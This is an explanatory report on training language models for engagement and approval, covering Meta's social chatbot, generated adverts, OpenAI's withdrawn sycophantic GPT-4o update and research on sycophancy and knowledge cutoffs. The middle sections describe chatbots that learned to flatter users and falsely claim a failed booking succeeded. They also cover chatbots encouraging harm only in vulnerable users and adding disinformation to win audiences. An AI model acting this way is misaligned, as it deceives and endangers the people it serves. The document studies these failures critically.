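The typical reply became more cheerful, less preachy and easier to read on a phone, without becoming much longer. The model also repeated certain phrases. Nie and colleagues reported frequencies of 4.14% for "OMG", 3.3% for "LOL" and 3.2% for "mind blown". They wrote a program to remove repeated phrases from the training examples and prompts, which reduced such phrases by 60% in live conversations.

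Optimising for engagement can't explain all of these changes, because Meta also deliberately steered the chatbot's style. Annotators always checked for stock phrases and needless refusals, and sometimes rewrote weak replies. The developers also filtered the comparisons so that the preference model wouldn't learn to favour replies just for having more words or emojis.

One experiment on emojis comes closer to isolating a cause. The developers removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not be rewarded directly. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to earlier turns in the conversations, whose style the chatbot copies and then exaggerates. Another possibility is that the reward model favoured exuberant wording, which remained in the scored text, and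 that emojis tend to accompany such wording. In either case, removing a habit from the scored text may not prevent it, so the developers also began cleaning up the prompts.

### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a version, Meta calculated its win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the new version's replies above the previous version's. A win rate of 50% means no predicted improvement, and successful versions typically scored between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on real users' conversations, the largest predicted improvement so far, but in the live test breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

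This is over-optimisation in a product that people were using. The chatbot had learned to write replies unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores for such replies were unreliable. Meta had a warning in conversations from its internal testing, where the reward model gave version 12 a win rate of only 43.7% against its predecessor. Version 12 also used emojis heavily, which Nie and colleagues say can look formulaic and inauthentic. But emoji use had already risen sharply in version 11, one of the most successful releases, so emojis alone don't explain the failure.

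The KL penalty did not prevent it. One possible reason is that Meta's reference model was a moving average of the starting model and later checkpoints, so it followed the chatbot as training went on. Such a penalty discourages sudden changes but allows a large total drift if the chatbot changes gradually.

Afterwards, Meta decided to keep win rates below 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and to treat a wide gap between the two win rates as a sign of trouble. It used the user-signal models only to choose replies for imitation, and adjusted its data and annotation guidelines to reduce the emojis. Engagement rose again with versions 13 to 15. The limits are sensible, but they are based on a single failure among eight releases. Meta didn't release otherwise identical models with different win rates, so nobody knows whether 65% is the right limit or whether another company's reward model would need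 a different one.

### Lost maths, better acting

Nie and colleagues also compared version 7, the last before the public launch, with the Llama model it came from. The score on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, fell from 68.0 to 50.5, and the score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 86.0 to 66.6. Other scores fell less, including those on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (83.6 to 79.5), and GSM8K, a test of school-level maths (95.1 to 92.3). Meta had mixed some of Llama's original post-training data into the new training to limit these losses.

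These scores come from before Meta had trained on large-scale public traffic. They show how much ability the model lost when it was turned from a general assistant into a social chatbot. Fine-tuning for any narrow purpose can weaken a model's other skills, so the scores can't show how much of the loss came from pursuing engagement. The loss may not matter much for this product, since few people create chatbot characters to help with maths. It would matter more if a company trained its main assistant in the same way.

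The chatbot got better at staying in character. In conversations where testers mildly provoked it, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of prompts, the rate fell from about 27% in version 1 to 16% in version 15. Annotators had marked these violations and rewritten the replies when both options failed, so the improvement came from direct training. A developer can therefore improve engagement and obedience together, but these results don't show that improving one improves the other.

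Nie and colleagues report that general instruction-following rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, but Llama had scored 87.5% on the same kind of test before Meta changed the model. The later versions mostly recovered an ability that the early ones had lost.

None of the metrics in the report measures whether users benefited, for example by feeling less lonely, or whether they still had time for other things. Depth could have increased by 19.4% because users enjoyed the company more or because they had formed a habit they would rather break, and the engagement figures would be the same in either case.

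### Fifty versions of an email

A company can also use past engagement to guide a generator without retraining it. Lee, Samson and colleagues tried this on a promotional email with 5.1 million recipients (*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, 2026). Lee works at the University of Michigan, and the other seven authors work at Meta.

They started with human-written versions and used an ordinary language model to generate five alternatives to each. A small ranking model, trained on the same advertiser's past A/B tests, ordered the alternatives. The researchers then gave the ranked list to the language model, which generated critiques of the weaker attempts and five more alternatives. After a final ranking and a human review, they had 40 AI versions to test against 10 human ones. They sent all 50 equally often in the first of three batches, then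 shifted later batches towards the versions with the best chance of winning.

The best AI version had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human version, and the AI wrote all of the top six. Similar tests on a push notification and a second email gave leads of 46.7% and 36.2%. These leads are much larger than AdLlama's 6.7%, but they compare the best AI text with the best human one, whereas the AdLlama test averaged over everything its advertisers published.

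The AI also supplied 40 of the 50 versions, so even if authorship made no difference to the open rate, it would take all six top places about 24% of the time. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the average human one, and humans wrote at least two of those, so at most half of the AI's versions did better than the human average. The size of the lead suggests that the best AI text was unusually effective, but the company found it by generating many candidates and testing them on the public.

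The ranking model alone could not have identified the winning version, which it ranked only 19th. The version it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50. None of its top ten beat the best human version, but its top thirty included five of the six that did. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a model is good enough to help fill a shortlist but shouldn't choose what to publish.

A model that guides revisions can also steer the generator towards worse texts. In a separate offline check, the researchers let the generator revise its texts up to three times and scored the results with an independent model fitted to different experiments. The average gain over the first drafts was 0.355 after one revision, 0.221 after two and 0.160 after three. The model guiding the revisions scored the second round slightly higher than the first, so its scores did not reflect the decline. Version 12 showed the same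 pattern, but here no one had changed the generator's parameters. For the live tests, the researchers stopped after one revision.

Opening an email is a rather weak sign of interest, because people do it before reading the contents. Lee and colleagues don't report whether the winning versions led to more purchases.

### Videos made for clicks

Companies have begun to apply the same methods to video. *AgenticGen* describes a ByteDance system in which one model plans an advert and other programs produce it. The planner chooses a strategy, such as changing the music, rearranging existing clips or generating new ones, and then writes detailed instructions for ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 and the editing tool CapCut. Feedback from viewers trains the planner but not the video generator, so it can affect only the choice of story, music, clips and captions.

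ByteDance avoided one problem with Meta's advert data by showing videos at random. For each product, it showed 12 videos in a reserved share of TikTok's traffic, bypassing the usual ranking, and paired the video with the highest click rate with the one with the lowest. A reward model fitted to about a million such pairs identified the video with the higher click rate 60.85% of the time. Chance is part of the difficulty, because a video could have as few as 1,000 views, which at a click rate of 3% would mean about 30 clicks, give or take five or six.

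A click reward alone might encourage clickbait or overlook visual glitches, so ByteDance built a second reward model from human judgments of quality. This model agreed with the human judges on 69.5% of new pairs but picked the video with more clicks only 53.3% of the time, so quality, as TikTok's experts define it, barely predicted which video would get more clicks. The team trained the planner with each reward separately and then with both, and compared the resulting videos with those from a version trained only by imitation.

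| Reward in training | Wins according to the click model | Wins according to the quality model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Training on clicks barely raised the quality score. Adding the quality reward improved it with almost no loss in predicted clicks. But the scores came from the same kinds of reward model used in training, so a planner that had learned to exploit their errors would also have scored well.

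The live results don't have that weakness. In A/B tests on TikTok, training on feedback raised the click rate by 2.72% over the imitation-only version and the conversion rate (the share of clicks that led to a purchase or another action the advertiser wanted) by 2.63%. If the planner had only learned to attract idle clicks, the conversion rate should have fallen. ByteDance gives no margins of error for these figures. The imitation-only version had raised clicks by 3.48% over an older system that relied on manual settings, so the better workflow contributed at least as much as the training on feedback.

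Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users, has gone further towards personalised adverts. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender system that predicts a viewer's interests as a series of codes, some for subject and others for style. A language model turns the codes into a script, and other models add pictures, sound and effects. The main reward comes from actual and predicted clicks, likes and purchases. A video loses reward if its quality, or its match with the predicted interests, falls below a set threshold, and the penalty grows if the system keeps missing the threshold. This makes it harder for a badly made video to succeed on clicks alone.

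Advertising revenue rose by 1.87% compared with a strong existing recommender. Personalised video seems to account for only about half of this increase, although Cheng and colleagues credit the increase to it. Revenue rose by 0.90% when Kuaishou used the new interest codes only to choose among existing videos, so generating new ones added just under 1%. Generation takes too long to happen while someone scrolls, so Kuaishou stores finished videos by interest code and shows each viewer the closest match. The videos are therefore only partly personalised, because people with similar predicted interests can see the same one.

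In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe Walter, a prototype that learns to write posts from likes, replies and reposts on the social network Bluesky. They adjust each post's engagement for what its author usually receives, so that posts from famous accounts don't look better written merely because those accounts have more followers. They report better content and more stable training, but leave a comprehensive evaluation to future work and haven't shown that real readers respond more to Walter's posts.

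Walter's reward is also limited because it favours drafts that closely resemble successful old posts. The developers can't publish every draft to see how it does, so they compare each one with old posts, multiply its similarity to each post by that post's success, and use the highest product as the reward. They subtract points for copying and repetition, but a new kind of joke would still score low, however much readers might have enjoyed it.

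## Does training for approval make a model less truthful?

Training for approval can make a model less truthful, especially when the people giving approval can't check an answer or don't want to hear the accurate one. The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the update made the model too agreeable. Researchers have since reproduced parts of the problem, mostly with simulated audiences. How bad it gets seems to depend on what else the developer rewards.

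### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Altman admitted that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

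OpenAI says that during reinforcement learning it scores each answer on several measures, including whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

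An invented example shows how several harmless-looking changes could do this. Suppose the developer combines two rewards:

total reward = w · (main reward) + (1 − w) · (thumbs reward)

The model can give a candid answer or a flattering one, and starts by giving the candid one 80% of the time. The main reward is 1 for candour and 0 for flattery, and the thumbs reward is the reverse. Under the standard training objective with β = 0.2, the model ends up flattering about 3% of the time when the main reward's weight, w, is 0.7, 8% when it is 0.6, 20% at 0.5, 40% at 0.4 and 65% at 0.3. A developer who tested a single cut in w from 0.7 to 0.6 would see little harm, but four cuts of that size would make flattery the usual answer. OpenAI gives no actual weights, and real rewards are rarely exact opposites.

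Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared questions, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The results of both looked good, but neither test measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the positive results, and it released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

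OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check on the sycophantic version because it relied partly on the same kind of signal as the training. Users rated that version well, so a test that counted their ratings would favour it. When Meta released version 12 of its social chatbot, by contrast, the live test revealed the failure because engagement fell.

The effect of the thumbs-up data is hard to isolate in this episode, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison between versions with and without the new reward. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Most of the behaviour it described was misplaced encouragement, which can do harm without containing a false statement. OpenAI released no figures on whether the updated model made more factual errors.

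### Earlier warnings about heavy users

A November 2025 *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, suggests that trouble had started before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other executives received many strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The update, released in late April, can't have caused those conversations, though it may have made later ones worse.

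In the same month, OpenAI and a team at MIT published research on how ChatGPT affected people's emotional well-being. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. A more human-sounding voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a correlation, and people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more.

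OpenAI's safety researchers told the journalists that they had considered encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of serious harm to some users. Three unnamed employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries one explanation, that some people at the company considered the study too small and badly designed. Outsiders can read the research but can't easily verify this account of how OpenAI received it.

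The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI describes a failure of its tests in April and the journalists describe warnings the company received earlier. Neither account shows how much the wish for more engagement influenced the release. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among what its A/B tests measure, alongside thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices. If those patterns included how often people came back, engagement as well as approval counted in the update's favour, but OpenAI doesn't specify which patterns it used or how much weight they had.

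### An earlier experiment with thumbs-up training

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only individual replies marked good or bad, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies get for free.

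In one task, the user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another task, it learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. These behaviours appeared after only a few rounds of training.

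In a third task, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Some simulated users gave good ratings when it encouraged them to do something harmful, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage them, while treating everyone else properly. An average over all users would hardly show the problem.

Vulnerable users may have been easier to identify in the simulation than they would be in life. The researchers used another model to write a background for each user, and the backgrounds of the vulnerable 2% implied that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist. Real users may give fainter clues, though a chatbot that remembers months of conversation would have more of them. The ratings also came from models following instructions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback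 isn't representative of all users, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether competition for an audience has a similar effect on adverts, campaign speeches and social media posts. They trained two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The sales task used descriptions of electronics from Amazon, the election task used biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and the social media task used news articles. Each task had 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were instructed to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

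For each source, a model wrote two texts. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different characters, chose the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like. Some of the characters came from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the text that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each character thought of the two texts. For one source, the quantities to minimise were

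rejection fine-tuning: L₁ = −log π(winner | source)

text feedback: L₂ = L₁ − Σ log π(thoughtᵢ | source, both texts)

where π is the probability the model gives to a piece of text and the sum runs over all 20 characters. Comments can show which part of a sales pitch worked, whereas a vote applies to the whole pitch. Neither formula includes a KL penalty, although El and Zou trained for only one pass through the data. A training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so a small marketing firm could afford one.

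The researchers then had the simulated audience choose between each trained model and its untrained version. They report a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales and votes were simulated. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so "7.5%" means that the trained model won 57.5% of the choices.

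The table gives the share of texts that another model, GPT-4o, flagged for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two. The trained model's win rate is in brackets.

| Task and model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (won 50.1%) | 1.27% (won 50.5%) |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (won 56.3%) | 2.60% (won 55.9%) |
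| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (won 52.4%) | 7.23% (won 53.0%) |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (won 54.2%) | 6.41% (won 54.9%) |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (won 55.4%) | 4.79% (won 57.5%) |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (won 52.8%) | 5.53% (won 52.4%) |

Two of the three pairs of headline figures combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from Llama with text feedback. The election gain came from Llama, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that run. Both social media figures came from the same run, Qwen with text feedback.

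That social media result looks smaller in absolute terms. GPT-4o flagged 1.66% of the untrained model's posts (about 17 of 1,024) and 4.79% of the trained model's (about 49). The 188.6% increase is therefore a rise of 3.13 percentage points. This would still matter on a platform with millions of posts, but more than 95% of the trained model's posts passed the check.

The sales result is even weaker. Misrepresentation by Llama with text feedback rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14.0%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. El and Zou averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check. In two of those runs, the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%. The whole increase came from the third, in which the untrained model had an unusually low rate, so it could easily be noise in the judging.

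### The simulated audience and the judge

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, by similar or larger margins on average. Across two models, two training methods and five measures of harm, harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the original characters, but in 13 with the new audience. Populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average, but disinformation in the election task didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

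With the second audience, the largest reported increase in disinformation fell from 188.6% to 77.4%, although the trained Qwen model had the same rate of flagged posts both times, 4.79%. The increase was smaller because the untrained model's rate rose from 1.66% to 2.70%. A change of audience can't affect what an untrained model writes, so this rise is probably chance variation between samples of its posts. Disinformation probably did increase in this case, since 4.79% is well above either starting rate, but the exact size of the increase is unreliable.

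"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, because GPT-4o checked only for numbers that did not appear in the source. This check caught a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would have missed an invented quotation and could have flagged a harmless "100% committed". The sales check was broader and covered deceptive claims, such as a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the source gave no material. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 20 texts for each measure. The verdicts mostly agreed, but GPT-4o missed four of ten cases of unsafe encouragement.

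The researchers did test the appeal of the sales pitches on people. They showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to two groups, with 19 valid participants in each, and asked which description would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The significance calculation treats all 925 answers as independent, but they came from only 38 people, so it overstates the certainty. The test also doesn't show whether the descriptions deceived anyone, or whether a customer would have complained on finding that the case wasn't silicone.

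The size of the gains suggests that the models did not win mainly by making things up. Even if each additional flagged social media post had gone from winning no votes to winning all of them, those posts would account for only 3.1 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained. In sales, Llama gained nearly 6 points with at most a 0.3-point rise in misrepresentation. Most of the improvement must have come from changes that GPT-4o didn't flag, such as livelier wording. As in the experiments on political persuasion, the false claims look more like a by-product of a successful style than the reason it succeeded.

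No independent group seems to have published a replication. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini on the sales and social media tasks, but they report only its win rates, so all the results on harm come from two small models. Larger models might more reliably follow the instruction to stay faithful, or might violate it in subtler ways. Feedback from real people could also change the result because, as El and Zou point out, people know things that aren't in the text and can penalise a claim they recognise as false.

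### How people respond to flattery

Studies with simulated users show what would happen if people rewarded flattery, and experiments on real people suggest that they do, at least when they ask about their own quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms a person's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what the person said, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with an assurance that they did what was right for them.

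To find out how common this is, the Stanford group tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had voted that all of these posters were at fault, but on average the models told them they were not in 51% of cases. The votes reflect mainly American norms, and a majority that hears only one side of a quarrel can be wrong, but it is unlikely to be wrong in half of the cases. The group also gave the models 6,560 statements describing harmful, irresponsible or deceptive acts. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

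In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the second, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

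People who read the sycophantic reply to the imaginary dispute rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right than the other group did, and were 1.45 points less willing to make amends. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, at 1.04 and 0.49 points. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain these effects.

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. Cheng and colleagues argue that such ratings give developers a reason to keep sycophancy, and that training on them can directly increase it. They did not train a model on the ratings, so the claim about training depends on other evidence, including OpenAI's account of its update.

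Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants in total. They report that the models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did, and that a single conversation reduced participants' willingness to take responsibility.

The experiments measured what people intended to do shortly after a conversation, not whether they apologised or came back to the chatbot a week later. It is also hard to tell how the chatbots affected the accuracy of people's judgement, because the live study deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and some of the participants who felt more in the right may have been right. But since the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the average difference between the groups must have come from the chatbot and not from the facts of the quarrels.

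### Rewarding approval and truth together

Training for approval doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In El and Zou's social media task, the disinformation rate for Llama trained with text feedback fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while its posts became more popular. According to OpenAI, its main reward signal had kept sycophancy in check before the April update, while ChatGPT was also learning from what users liked. ByteDance similarly combined click and quality rewards for video adverts. A developer who rewards accuracy as well as approval can at least adjust the balance between them, rather than leaving accuracy to chance.

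One remedy is to wait longer before asking people whether they are satisfied. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and announced a plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but gave no results. Waiting longer should help when the truth eventually comes out. The simulated traveller who gave a thumbs-up to a false booking would give a very different rating at the airport. It would help less with advice about a quarrel, because someone who never apologises may never learn that the chatbot's advice was bad, and may go on trusting it.

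Another approach is to penalise dishonesty separately. Williams and colleagues tried two versions of this. Mixing standard safety examples into the training improved the chatbot's results on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Having a language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but in some tasks the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filter didn't catch. A separate honesty reward can therefore be over-optimised like any other reward. The Google researchers who measured sycophancy in PaLM had more success with a narrower target, and reported that fine-tuning on simple synthetic examples reduced sycophancy.

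Another option is a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to a reference model during training. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues on a related problem, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more widely. The penalty reduced the misbehaviour but also made the model worse at its intended task. If the reference model is already sycophantic, staying close to it also preserves the sycophancy.

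OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. Such a test would probably have caught the April update, whose faults were obvious to users within days. A model that flatters only the most vulnerable users would be harder to catch. The manipulative chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A useful test would have to include simulated vulnerable users and report their results separately from everyone else's.

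OpenAI also proposed giving users more control, including a choice of personalities. Someone who wants candid criticism could then ask for it. But someone in a quarrel may choose the personality that takes their side, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that many would rate that conversation highly.

Some evidence suggests that later models improved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab behind the earlier study tested a newer OpenAI model in simulated mental health crisis conversations and found it significantly better, though it still had trouble responding when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

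## What can a model not produce because its training data ends?

A model can't dependably produce anything that first appeared after its training data ends, unless somebody supplies it. It may produce a few new things by luck or by recombining old ones. Facts, style and taste all go out of date, but not necessarily at the same time. A chatbot might name this year's song contest winner in last year's slang, and a reward model might keep giving high scores to a kind of joke that people no longer find funny.

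Researchers have measured outdated facts in some detail. The evidence on style comes mostly from models trained on almost no text written after 1930 or, in some cases, 1913. The evidence on taste comes mainly from one table in Meta's report on its social chatbot.

### Why a cutoff isn't a clean line

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5's training data runs to August 2025, but that its "reliable knowledge cutoff" is May 2025. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only the August date. For a newer model, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 for both dates.

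A model's knowledge of the last few months before its training data ends tends to be patchy, because people keep writing about events long after they happen. Suppose people publish 1,000 pages about a song contest in the month it takes place, and then 200 a month in reviews, biographies and arguments about who should have won. A model whose training data ends after the first month could learn from 1,000 pages, while one whose data ends two years later could learn from 5,800. New slang is harder still to learn, because pages that use a word usually appear before pages that explain it.

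Old copies of pages also stay in the data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured the effect on an earlier generation of open models. They took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well each model predicted each version, using perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

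where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A model that gives every correct token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower number means a better match. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The training data for one set of models, RedPajama, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the models best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in the data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose newer collections still contain a lot of old text. The developers' programs for removing duplicates missed copies that differed only slightly, sometimes just in spacing. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still collected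 its articles from other sites that had copied them.

Models trained on the Pile dataset matched their stated cutoff for Wikipedia, March 2020, because the dataset's creators had deliberately included that month's copy three times. Models trained on a version with duplicates removed had an earlier effective cutoff, so removing duplicates can also remove the repetition that makes a model match the latest version of a page. *New York Times* articles didn't have this problem because they aren't rewritten every month, and the models' perplexity on them rose at about the stated cutoff.

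### Newer models

Companies with closed models rarely release the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity, so researchers have to ask the models questions. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, choosing ones that nobody could have answered reliably beforehand. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one. The researchers then used a statistical program to look for dates after which a model's average score dropped.

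| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
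| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its own cutoff is a poor way to find it. The developer's date was roughly right for most of these models, but gpt-oss-120b scored much worse on news starting ten months before its stated cutoff. It averaged only 0.72 out of 2 on earlier news, so part of the problem may be poor recall of news from any date.

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops may have had its main training first and a smaller update later. But at least a dozen models from nine companies had a drop in February 2023, which seems unlikely if each drop reflects one company's training schedule. The questions may have become harder from that month, or something may have changed in the web data that all the companies use.

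Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, so its low score on them could partly reflect training to decline as well as missing knowledge. An event's date also doesn't settle whether a model can answer questions about it, so *FutureBench* (2026), a test of how models use new documents, first tests each question without any document.

A model can also have learned about a change and still give outdated answers. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed the official address of almost everyone in the country. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models on the reform in Vietnamese and found that at least 20 had learned about it. When asked undated questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a date to the question raised this share to as much as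 100% for some models. An undated question about an old address resembles the many years of text written before the reform, and these models tended to give answers that matched that text.

Outdated habits also show up in grammar. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). They took the first year for which present and future verbs were more likely than past ones as the model's implied current year. In 13 models with only pretraining, this was within 0.85 years of the true cutoff on average, while the Wikipedia method was out by 2.71 years. But the two methods measure different things, so a model could use the right tense for 2022 and still describe a football club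 as Wikipedia did in 2019.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

The effect of a cutoff on style is easier to see in a model whose training data ends long ago. Training a modern model further on old books isn't enough, because it still contains everything it learned before. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, makes this point about MonadGPT, a modern model adapted in this way. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, describes one trained on Polish from before 1918.

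The largest English one is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compared it with a "modern twin" of the same design trained on web pages. The two were similar at basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to somebody in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Transcription errors may explain some of the rest, since scanning software often garbles old print.

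Historical models can converse and write plausible prose for their period, but they often cannot describe well-known events from it. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on such events, requiring both the right year and some correct detail. Their own model, TypewriterLM, succeeded on 6.2% of events before its 1913 cutoff and 0.1% of those afterwards. The version of talkie trained for conversation scored 34.5% and 0%. A historical model's failure to describe a later event is therefore weak evidence about the cutoff, unless the model can describe similar events from before it.

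When one of these models describes a later event, the most likely explanation is that later text leaked into its training data. An early version of talkie had information about President Roosevelt's New Deal laws, which came after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 US Civil Rights Act to a long-running publication that a library had catalogued under the year it began.

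They also tried to separate outdated topics from outdated style. In the HellaSwag test, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The researchers first removed passages that needed modern knowledge, leaving timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing. This hardly changed the scores. They then had Claude rewrite passages in the prose of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

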